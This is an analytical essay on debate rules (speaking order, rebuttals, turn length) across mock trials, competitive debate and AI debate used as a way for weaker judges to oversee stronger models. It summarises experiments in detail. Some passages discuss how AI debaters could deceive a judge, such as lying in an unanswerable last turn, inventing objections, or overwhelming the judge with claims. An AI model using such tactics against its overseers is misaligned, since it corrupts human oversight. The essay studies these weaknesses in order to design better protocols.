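Engel and colleagues used a case in which the evidence did point to an answer. A company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness places Hans at the scene, and someone saw a car there of the same uncommon type that he drives. In his favour, a witness saw him shortly afterwards in a place that would have been hard to reach in time. Under the rules of probability, the evidence put the probability of his guilt above 99.9%. Participants read the case online as mock jurors, saw each item only once, and were told to convict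 only if they had no reasonable doubt.

The first study had 221 participants. Some saw all the incriminating evidence before the exculpating evidence, and others saw the two kinds mixed. About half of each group gave a provisional verdict midway. The second study had 332 participants and added a third order, in which the incriminating evidence came last.

In the first study, jurors thought Hans less likely to be guilty when the exculpating evidence came last. Among those who gave no provisional verdict, the average estimate was about 52%, compared with 64% for the mixed order. They also convicted him less often, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The second study found a clearer effect on verdicts. The first three columns of figures below show what Engel and colleagues' statistical model predicts for jurors who gave a provisional verdict. The last column covers jurors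 who did not, and is calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Order of evidence | Leaned toward conviction midway | Final estimate that Hans was guilty | Convicted him | Convicted him, with no provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exculpating evidence last | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% | 28% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% | 41% |
| Incriminating evidence last | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 55% |

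Moving the incriminating evidence from the beginning to the end raised the conviction rate by about 25 percentage points. The evidence that the mixed order differed from either extreme was weaker.

Jurors reversed themselves after the halfway point. Those who had seen only incriminating evidence were the most inclined to convict at that stage and the least inclined at the end. Engel and colleagues interpret this as jurors correcting for having heard only one side, and conclude that courts need not worry about provisional opinions. But if these jurors were correcting, they overdid it, since they ended up more lenient than those who saw the evidence mixed. The belief-adjustment model predicts this kind of overshoot. The last column is harder to explain with the model, because jurors there gave a single verdict at the end and showed the same recency effect. Perhaps people revise their beliefs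 as they read even when nobody asks them to.

Wojciechowski and colleagues found that legal training offers little protection against order effects. They gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exculpating part, and the participants rated the suspect's guilt after reading both. All four groups gave more weight to the part they read last. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the order moved the final rating by 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The professionals may be less susceptible, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The participants read the cases unsupervised, so some may have ignored the intended order, but a supervised follow-up with psychology students found the same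 effect.

In this study, when participants rated the first part before reading the second, their final ratings moved further toward the second part. Asking judges for provisional opinions during a debate could therefore increase the advantage of speaking last.

### An order that favours the defendant

Since the evidence against Hans was overwhelming, the conviction rate in Engel and colleagues' experiment is also the judges' accuracy. The speaking order most favorable to the defendant was the least accurate, with about a third of jurors convicting. Under the order that gave the prosecution the last word, nearly 58% convicted. Engel and colleagues still recommend the order most favorable to the defendant, as their title makes clear.

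They can do so consistently because they treat a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal. Their experiment had only one defendant, who was almost certainly guilty, so it shows a bias toward acquittal but can't show whether speaking order affected the jurors' ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. If the same bias applies to innocent defendants, letting the defence speak last would save some of them from prison.

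Whether that is a good trade depends on how many defendants are innocent. In the experiment, giving the defence the last word cut convictions of guilty people from 58% to 33%. Suppose it also cuts convictions of innocent people from 15% to 5%, which are invented figures. If half of 100 defendants are innocent, the rule frees about 12 more guilty people and saves 5 innocent ones. If only 10 are innocent, it frees about 22 more guilty people and saves 1 innocent one. The rule is worth having in the first case but not the second, judged by the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

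Spottswood objects to using speaking order to protect defendants. Courts already protect them by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a system that also tilted every other rule in their favour would never convict anyone. He would keep the high standard of proof and make the other rules as neutral as possible. This seems right where a neutral order is available, because a standard of proof is explicit about how much doubt should prevent a conviction, while the size of an order effect is hard to predict or control.

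The last word may not help the defence in every kind of decision. Spottswood cites work by Birte Englich and colleagues on sentencing, where the prosecutor proposes a punishment before the defence does. They called the last word a hidden disadvantage and suggested that defendants would do better to speak first.

### When the first word counts for more

Several mock trials have found a primacy effect instead. In 1982, Donald Pennington found that strong witness statements had more influence on verdicts when they came early. Thomas Pyszczynski and Lawrence Wrightsman kept the evidence the same and varied the length of the opening statements. A detailed prosecution opening led to more convictions even when the defence's was also detailed. A detailed defence opening helped the defence only when the prosecution's had been brief. The jurors seemed to adopt the first full account they heard and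 fit the later evidence into it.

Spottswood reviews this conflicting literature and argues that two features of a trial help determine whether earlier or later evidence has more influence. The first is a pause before the verdict. In experiments on memory for lists of words, people who were tested immediately remembered over 90% of the last items, about 65% of the first and 40% of those in the middle. A distraction of ten to thirty seconds removed the advantage for the last items but not for the first. Pennington's jurors heard a judge sum up the case before they decided, which may have had a similar effect. The second feature is whether jurors form judgments while they hear the evidence. José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson found that later evidence had more influence when jurors rated guilt after every statement. When jurors waited until the end, evidence of innocence helped the defendant most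 if it came first, unless the jurors had already received background information that suggested guilt.

Real jurors usually wait and hear instructions before deliberating, so Spottswood expects earlier arguments to sway them more than later ones in American trials. The evidence for this is weak, since some experiments found that later arguments had more influence even when jurors judged only at the end, and Engel and colleagues have since reported two more such experiments. Thinking harder may not prevent order effects either. Saul Kassin and colleagues showed mock jurors an ambiguous confession video between arguments from each side. Jurors who enjoyed difficult thinking were swayed more by the first argument, perhaps because they used it to interpret the video, while the others were swayed more by the last.

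Kassin and Wrightsman suggested that interim summations, in which lawyers explain the evidence at intervals during the trial, could reduce order effects. These summations should stop one side's story from going unchallenged for days, but they might encourage jurors to judge step by step, which could replace a primacy effect with a recency effect. Spottswood proposes replacing the two partisan opening statements with one neutral "statement of the dispute" and having a neutral official arrange the witnesses. He warns against giving one side the first word and the other the last, because the two advantages may not be equal.

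### The last word in competitive debate

Canadian parliamentary debate gives the government side both the first word and the last. The government speaks for seven minutes, the opposition for seven, the government for seven and the opposition for ten. The government then has three minutes for a final rebuttal. Paul-Erik Veel, writing in the *Monash Debating Review*, analysed 188 rounds from a 2006 tournament at McGill University and found that the government won only 43.6% of them.

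If both sides were equally likely to win, a split this uneven would occur slightly less than one time in ten, so the result is only weak evidence that the format disadvantages the government. It is stronger evidence that speaking first and last does not give a team a large advantage. To explain the government's difficulties, Canadian debaters had suggested that judges might expect more of the side that proposes a change, and that three minutes might be too short to answer the ten-minute speech just before.

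If the second explanation were right, a longer rebuttal should help. The rules let government teams move a minute from their opening speech to their rebuttal, and about two thirds did. After adjusting for the teams' relative strength and other factors, Veel found that these teams were about 21 percentage points less likely to win, or 13 points in a simpler model. Moving the minute may have hurt their opening more than it helped their rebuttal. But teams with weaker cases may also have chosen this option more often.

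Side win rates like these combine the effects of order, speech length and the burden of proposing something. A British Parliamentary tournament could separate these factors better, because all speeches are the same length and each side has an opening team and a closing team.

### Sequential and simultaneous AI debates

In a sequential AI debate, the second debater has the advantage of the last word and one more chance to reply. Over three rounds, it can answer all three of its opponent's turns, while the first debater can answer only two. In a simultaneous debate, each can answer two.

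*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a weaker model as judge. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. The second debater would have won about half of these if speaking order made no difference, but it won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings.

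Speaking order may not be the whole explanation, because the debater who went first also chose which side to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge that Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with the model's own views, and models often switched to the side that such a judge would prefer. But the actual judge was instructed to be objective and wasn't given this description. Since the models were more persuasive when they defended their original views, the first debater may often have picked the harder side. Having each model open once wouldn't solve this if both chose the same side when they opened. On average, the judge favoured the same answer in 86% of the sequential debates on a question, which suggests that the choice of side mattered a great deal. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether either format made the judge more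 accurate.

Most AI debate experiments give both sides an equal chance to reply by having them write simultaneously, but the judge still has to read one side's turn first. Experimenters can correct for this by showing an AI judge the same debate twice with the order swapped and averaging the verdicts, as Khan and colleagues did. If a judge gives the arson side a 70% chance of being right when its turns come second and 50% when they come first, the average is 60%, and neither side gains from its position. This doesn't work for a sequential debate, because swapping the turns would put replies before the arguments they answer. Experimenters would have to hold a second debate with the other side opening, which doubles the number of turns to generate and produces different arguments.

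Having a judge read the debate in both orders removes the judge's order bias, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which side is right. It also works less well for people, who remember the debate when they read it again. Experimenters can instead show half of the human judges one order and half the other, so that the bias cancels out on average, but each verdict may still depend on the order that judge saw.

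A disadvantage of simultaneous debate is that the debaters cannot answer each other within a round. In the warehouse case, one side might spend its first turn on the insurance policy while the other writes about the wiring, and neither could reply to the other's point until the second round. The problem is worst in the final round, when both sides can make claims that nobody will answer, whereas in a sequential debate only the last speaker can. Experimenters could reduce the harm by banning new arguments in the last round, much as American policy debate does in its rebuttals, provided that the judge could recognise and ignore any that appeared.

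Order effects are harder to avoid in debates about one proposed answer, because a critic can't assess an answer before seeing it. Someone then has to decide whether the critic or the proposer speaks last, just as a legal system has to choose between prosecution and defence. If judges favour the last speaker, finishing with the critic would make them reject more answers, both wrong and correct. A developer who mainly fears rewarding wrong answers might accept that, but Spottswood's objection applies here too, since the developer could get a similar result more predictably by asking the judge how probable it is that the answer is correct and raising the threshold for accepting it. Holding some debates with each side speaking last would show how large the order effect is.

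### Agents who decide together

When AI agents discuss a question and then vote, without a separate judge, the first speaker can have the advantage. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one answer 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects such as science and mathematics. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority's final answer became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues repeated this with ten combinations of models.

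The strong model had more influence when it spoke first. On questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers alone and the group settled on one of the two, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when the strong model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Both figures were higher than the strong model's 62.3% alone, so the discussion helped in either order.

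The difference from adversarial debate probably arises because the agents can change their answers. An agent that speaks first influences what the others write, and they may already agree with it by the time they vote. Opposing debaters have to defend their assigned answers whatever they hear, so the first speaker can't win them over and has to persuade the judge. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model to be less agreeable, its influence when speaking last rose by nearly 10 percentage points, which fits this explanation. It may also have mattered that the weaker agents outnumbered the strong model, because a model that speaks last often has to overcome two agents that already agree.

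Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which agents wrote their views independently and the researchers changed only the order in which the other agents read them. Views read later had more influence, which is the same kind of bias that Engel and colleagues found in their mock trials. Zhang's experiment is closer to a judge reading a finished transcript.

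## Rebuttal and the number of rounds

After both sides have stated their case, the rules can have the judge decide immediately or let the sides answer each other first. A rebuttal may expose a mistake or raise a fact the judge hasn't heard, but it may also just repeat the opening at greater length. Every extra round also uses up some of the judge's attention.

### A judge who can hear only two arguments

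In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) modelled a judge who has time to hear only part of the evidence. In a version set in the burnt warehouse, five experts each inspect a different part of the building and write a report pointing to either arson or faulty wiring. The reports are equally informative, so the judge wants to side with the majority. Both debaters have read all five, but the judge can learn the contents of only two. Debaters can't misrepresent a report, and they present only reports that favour their own side. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules under which the judge decides wrongly in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of findings.

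If the judge had time for three reports, she wouldn't need a debate. She could ask the arson side for three reports in its favour and rule against it if it couldn't produce them. Since she has time for only two, she can hear both from one side or one from each.

If the arson side presents both reports and any two are enough to win, the judge errs in all ten combinations in which exactly two reports point to arson. She errs less often if she divides the reports into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requires two from the same group. Any three reports must include two from the same group, so the arson side still wins whenever it should. It wins wrongly in only four combinations, those in which exactly two reports favour it and both are in the same group.

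If each side presents one report without seeing the other's choice, the best rule leaves ten combinations in which the judge has an even chance of being wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein count these as five mistakes. If the wiring side hears the arson side's report before choosing its own, the number of mistakes falls to three.

| Format | Combinations misjudged, out of 32 | Accuracy if all are equally likely |
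|---|---|---|
| One speaker presents two reports | 4 | 87.5% |
| Simultaneous, one report each | 5 | 84.4% |
| Sequential, one report each | 3 | 90.6% |

To do this well, the sequential format needs the odd-looking rule that the wiring side wins only if it gives one of the answers listed here.

| Report presented by the arson side | Winning answers for the wiring side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
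| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the arson side presents report 2 and the wiring side answers with report 1. From these two reports alone, the judge can't tell which side the majority supports. But the wiring side would have answered with report 3 or report 5 if either had been in its favour, so the judge can infer that both point to arson. She now knows the findings of four reports after hearing only two. Three of the five point to arson, so she rules for the arson side.

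This is why the judge has to weigh an answer according to the report it answers. Report 1 loses as an answer to report 2 but wins as an answer to report 5. If the judge accepted any favourable report as a good answer, the wiring side could nearly always give one, and she would learn nothing from its choice about the reports she hadn't heard. Under the best rule, two reports can even beat each other. The arson side wins if it opens with report 1 and the wiring side answers with report 3, and it also wins if it opens with report 3 and the wiring side answers with report 1.

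Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already reason a little like this. They asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but time to mention only one. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In another scenario, about which of two television channels was better on most weekdays, 69% of 58 students thought a report about Wednesday answered one about Tuesday better than a report about Thursday did. A debater who skips Wednesday seems to be admitting that Wednesday's evidence favours the other side. But the surveys measured what people expect to persuade an audience, and an audience that reasons this way won't necessarily be right more often.

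In this model, a reply helps the judge only slightly, and the benefit is easily lost. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that real judges use rules they can state in ordinary language, such as "answer an Asian city with another Asian city, and any other city with another from outside Asia". With that rule, the judge in a sequential debate about the five capitals would misjudge seven combinations. If she instead heard a single speaker who had to present two cities from the same category, she would misjudge only four. So a judge who can't draw the subtle inference may do better without the reply.

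Replies become much more powerful if debaters can make claims without proving them. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which the arson side names three reports that it says support arson, and the wiring side wins if it can show that one of them doesn't. The judge reads at most one report and never makes a mistake. If most of the reports point to arson, the arson side can name three that do. Otherwise, at least one of its three claims must be false. This is very close to what AI researchers hope for from debate, but it works only if the opponent knows which claim is false and can prove it with a single document.

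### Reading comprehension with and without replies

The early experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to argue for either the correct or an incorrect answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The two writers on a question worked independently, and each wrote an argument of up to 500 characters, accompanied by one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. They did better when they also had the quotations, but adding the arguments did not help them further. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because neither addressed the other's weaknesses, and that debate might need several turns.

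Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Writers produced a counterargument to each original argument. The judges, chosen for performing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They judged each question after the opening arguments and again after the counterarguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with the quotations but no arguments.

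The counterarguments made no significant difference. Under a payment scheme that only mildly encouraged judges to abstain when unsure, judges who had the arguments chose the correct answer 72.8% of the time before the counterarguments and 72.2% after. Judges who had only the quotations were correct 74.8% of the time at both judgments. Under a scheme that encouraged abstention more strongly, the share of correct answers rose at the second judgment by about 4 percentage points with the arguments and about 3 without them.

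A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found a clear benefit from debate on questions from the same collection. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could see only the short passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, then took turns with the judge, who could ask questions, explain what she found unconvincing and say how likely she thought each answer was. She also decided when to stop. Each extra round lowered her score slightly, by about as much as she would gain by raising her probability for the correct answer from 80% to 83%.

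Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story.

These experiments differed in so many ways that the extra rounds may have had little to do with the different result. Hiding the story is the best-supported explanation, because judges who could skim it had less to learn from the debaters. The Anthropic *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment that hid the story but allowed no replies. Two copies of a model each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and a model acting as judge was right 73.1% of the time, or 77.7% after training. Judges who saw only the question and the possible answers scored about 67%, so arguments can evidently help a judge who lacks the text even when nobody answers them.

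The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judging with arguments to judging without them, whereas Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a reply in a debate with a hidden text. That would require stopping some debates after the opening statements and asking the judges for a verdict.

Michael and colleagues think that the open-ended length may also have helped. Debaters can lie safely in the last turn of a fixed-length debate, but if the judge can always ask for another round, every lie is risky, so they may lie less. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The judge's questions are a less promising explanation. In preliminary experiments with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from allowing questions, and they note that Khan and colleagues had a similar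 result.

The debaters' skill mattered. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater under the same rules, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although these debates ran longer than those between people, at 3.8 rounds on average, GPT-4 engaged less with its opponent's arguments. Judges rated this engagement at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.5 for people. GPT-4 also repeated more evidence, with over a third of the text it quoted having already appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

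Another round might have prevented some of the human judges' mistakes. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped as soon as they changed their minds, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose requiring one more round in both situations. But the judges made only about 25 mistakes, so these percentages represent about eight debates. Judges presumably also stopped early in some easy debates and got them right, so we can't tell how many mistakes an extra round would have prevented.

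### One critique, with and without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested rebuttals more directly in May 2026, by removing them from otherwise identical debates. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the version without rebuttals, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening. The main comparison is open consultancy, which has no critic.

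The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The judge saw everything the debaters saw. A program could check every solution, so Elasky and colleagues knew which were right.

They measured the judges by macro-F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight. The F1 score for the verdict "correct" is twice the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, divided by the number it accepts plus the number that are correct. The score for "incorrect" is calculated the same way from rejections and incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.95 on "correct" but 0 on "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

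The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The scores with and without rebuttals come from a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The final number in each Qwen and gpt-oss model name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over open consultancy | Debate with rebuttals | Debate without rebuttals |
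|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, but the size of the gain is uncertain. With only 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence intervals for the logic results run from about 6 points to well over 20. The gain for the larger Qwen pair on code halved, to 7.3 points, when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better in consultancy. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of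 correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Scores moved by less than 2 points, up in some pairings and down in others, and in the three successful pairings judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Debates without rebuttals still included one reply, because the critic's opening responds to the proposer's solution. The result therefore means that further exchanges added very little to that first reply, not that replies are useless. Glazer and Rubinstein's sequential debate also stops after one reply.

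The debaters also had less to argue about than in a debate with assigned sides, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Proposers were right about 60% to 74% of the time, so critics probably agreed in most debates. Rebuttals can't do much when both debaters think the solution is correct. A commenter on the companion post objected that a critic with no duty to disagree isn't adversarial, and that the format is really a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. Their result is therefore better evidence about second opinions than about rebuttals between committed opponents.

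The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, since judges can score higher by using both verdicts more evenly, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could account for about 1 point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair. They also recalculated the results using the share of correct solutions that judges accepted minus the share of wrong ones, which directly measures how well judges tell the two apart. Debate still did significantly better in all the pairings where they had found a benefit.

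The companion post adds mathematics problems, with similar results. Removing the rebuttals raised the score by 2 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5 for the smaller one, and lowered it by 2 for gpt-oss. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after a full debate and 75.0 when it read the solution with no debate, so debate beat consultancy only because consultancy lowered the judge's score.

### Why the critic helped some judges

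Elasky and colleagues think a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims for itself instead of summarising them.

The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's own verdicts were more accurate than those of a judge who had seen only the solution. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally accurate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that had served as debater and critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This was because the new judge, which could already see what the critic saw, did much better in consultancy and no better in debate.

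All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the pairings where debate failed. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that debate helps because checking is easier than solving.

For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues read samples of the judges' reasoning and recorded whether each judge had worked through the problem for itself. In the successful pairings, judges did this in at least 78% of the reviewed correct verdicts, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did it in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge showed a similar decline. With a critic, these judges tended to report only what each side had said.

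However, the two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so these experiments can't show whether both are necessary. The companion post also casts doubt on how much checking the successful judges did. The larger Qwen judge assessed about 88% of answers correctly when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which must explain part of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgment and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".

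If that is right, it would also explain why the rebuttals had no effect. The critic commits to a position in its opening and can't change it later, so a judge who simply adopts that position can decide before the rebuttals begin.

### When another round should help

Several rounds can be better than one, though returns seem to diminish quickly. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used AI debates to judge whether chatbots had given harmful answers, and measured how well the verdicts agreed with a benchmark's labels, corrected for chance agreement. The score was 0.57 with no debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then slightly lower after four and five. The first round provided about three quarters of the total gain, and the differences between later rounds are small and may be noise.

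Whether a rebuttal helps should depend on which mistakes the critic makes. A critic can attack a correct solution or approve an incorrect one. The proposer can answer a false attack, but if the critic approves an incorrect solution, neither side has any reason to point out the error, however many rounds there are. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of incorrect solutions, especially on the logic puzzles, so the proposers had few false attacks to answer.

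Rebuttals would be more valuable if more of the critic's objections were false, but they can do more harm than good when few are. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a critic makes 100 objections, and the proposer's rebuttals persuade the judge to dismiss 60% of the false ones and 10% of the sound ones. If only 10 of the objections are false, the rebuttals correct 6 mistakes and cause 9 new ones. If 40 are false, they correct 24 and cause 6.

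The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues were not trained to win debates. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge has a reason to invent objections, and a weak judge may not notice. This could be why, in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an extra rebuttal turn helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard judge. The rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word, so speaking order could explain some of the effect.

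*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitates training by generating many solutions and selecting those most likely to win over a weak judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles, but on formal mathematical proofs it made the selected solutions less accurate and the judge more likely to accept them. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so the difference between tasks may not replicate.

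It is also unclear how far Elasky and colleagues' result applies to work that no program can check. A judge can test a critic's claim about code by working through an example. But if the critic says that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, the judge may need to hear the proposer's defence before deciding whether the objection matters. A second round can also help when the debate is about a long document that the judge hasn't read, because it can bring out a passage that both openings left out. But if the judge can't assess the objection or the defence, another exchange may only give it more claims that it can't check.

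The possibility of a rebuttal might also affect debaters who never give one. Inventing a flaw is riskier for a critic in training if the proposer may get to answer. Michael and colleagues similarly expect lying to be riskier when the judge can always ask for another round. Elasky and colleagues couldn't observe this effect because they tested finished models without training them on the verdicts. A developer might therefore need rebuttals during training, even if a single critique is enough once the models are in use.

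## Turn length and interruption

A rebuttal can expose a mistake only if the speaker has enough room to explain it. Most debate formats limit the length of a turn, and some also let an opponent or a judge interrupt. Researchers have often measured how these rules affect who speaks and who wins, but rarely whether they help judges reach the truth more often.

### The cost of answering a claim

Very short turns favour a simple falsehood over a complicated correction. In the warehouse dispute, the arson side might write, "He took out a new policy three weeks before the fire." The wiring side may need to explain that a bank required the policy for a loan the owner had applied for months earlier, and that the policy covers less than he lost. In thirty words, it can do little more than deny the accusation. Short turns also leave terms undefined. If one side uses "faulty wiring" to mean wiring that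 broke the building code and the other means wiring that could start a fire, they may argue about different claims for the rest of the debate. A debater can also exploit this ambiguity, which is one reason to let the other side ask questions.

Long turns let a speaker make more claims than the opponent has time to answer. Suppose a claim takes 20 words to assert and 60 to refute. A speaker can then make 15 claims in a 300-word turn, but an opponent with the same limit can refute only five. Debaters call this tactic a Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish, whose debating style the anthropologist Eugenie Scott criticised in 1994.

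The table repeats the calculation for other limits, assuming that both sides get the same number of words.

| Words per turn | Claims one side can make | Claims the other side can refute | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 300 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 900 | 45 | 15 | 30 |

A shorter word limit per turn leaves the judge with fewer unanswered claims, but the opponent can still answer no more than a third of the claims made, and a limit below 60 words leaves no room for a full refutation. Only an unequal limit would correct this imbalance, such as giving the replying side three times as many words, but that side might use the extra space to make new claims.

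How the judge treats unanswered claims probably matters more than the exact length limit. If every unchallenged argument stands, as in many debating competitions, a debater gains by making more claims than the opponent can answer (a gallop). Flynn softens this convention by advising that a team can leave minor points unanswered. An opposition that demolishes 17 of the government's 19 points, including all the important ones, should win. A stricter judge could treat one proven falsehood as a reason to distrust everything else the speaker said. The opponent would then need only 60 words to rebut the worst claim. Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about three named reports works on the same principle. But an honest debater who made one careless mistake would also lose under this rule.

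The calculation also complicates the central hope of AI debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A competent opponent may be able to expose every lie but need more words than the liar used. For debate to work, the refutation has to fit within both the word limit and the judge's patience.

### Limits in use

Speeches in the main competitive formats typically last between four and eight minutes, according to Aktar and colleagues. AI debaters usually get far less space. Khan and colleagues asked their models for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Carro and colleagues told debaters to stay within 100 words so that human judges would keep paying attention. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story.

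| Setting | Limit | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Usually 30 minutes per side, including answers to questions | 4,500 |
| World Schools debate | 8-minute speeches, then a 4-minute reply for each side | 1,200 and 600 |
| Policy debate | 8-minute speeches, then 5-minute rebuttals | 1,200 and 750, at ordinary speed |
| British Parliamentary debate | 7-minute speeches | 1,050 |
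| Lincoln-Douglas debate (one against one) | Speeches of 3 to 7 minutes | 450 to 1,050 |
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters per turn | 130 |
| Khan and colleagues | 70 to 150 words per turn | 70 to 150 |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 words per turn | 100 |

The word counts for speech assume 150 words a minute. Some AI experiments used turn lengths outside the usual range. The debating systems in *DS@GT at Touché* (2025) had a limit of 60 words per turn, while *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a test of how well AI models assess debate speeches, used speeches of up to 600 words. When a generated speech was too long, the experimenters cut sentences from the end until it fitted, which may have removed some speeches' conclusions.

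A time limit restricts how much a speaker can say only if people speak at a normal rate. Lincoln's Inn, one of London's four professional societies for barristers, warns its members against "debate speed", which it says is often double the normal rate at university societies. At 300 words a minute, an eight-minute speech has room for 120 twenty-word claims, compared with 60 at 150 words a minute. The opponent can also speak twice as fast, so the share of claims that go unanswered stays the same, but the judge has to follow twice as many. In a 1969 review of experiments with speeded-up recordings, Emerson Foulke and Thomas Sticht concluded that comprehension falls quickly beyond about 275 words a minute. Trained policy debate judges may cope better than the listeners in those experiments. The Inn tells its members to watch the judge's pen and slow down if the judge can't keep up.

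American trials have no standard time limit, but judges can impose one. In 1983 a federal appeals court approved a limit of 26 days per side in an antitrust case between MCI and AT&T. The Supreme Court ruled in *Herring v. New York* (1975) that a trial judge may limit closing arguments to a reasonable length but may not refuse to hear them. Some judges and arbitrators use a chess clock, which gives each side a total number of hours to divide among its own witnesses, cross-examination and argument. An AI debate could similarly give each side a total number of words, so that an honest debater could answer minor points briefly and save words for points that need a long explanation. The final turn would still need its own limit, because a dishonest debater could save its words for a last turn that nobody can answer.

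Word limits can be hard to enforce. Khan and colleagues found that one of their models, Claude 2.1, sometimes wrote 70 words more than they had asked for. Counting words isn't precise enough when AI debaters have to fit a time limit for speech, because words take different amounts of time to say. The system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) converts each draft to audio, measures its length, and revises the text until it fits.

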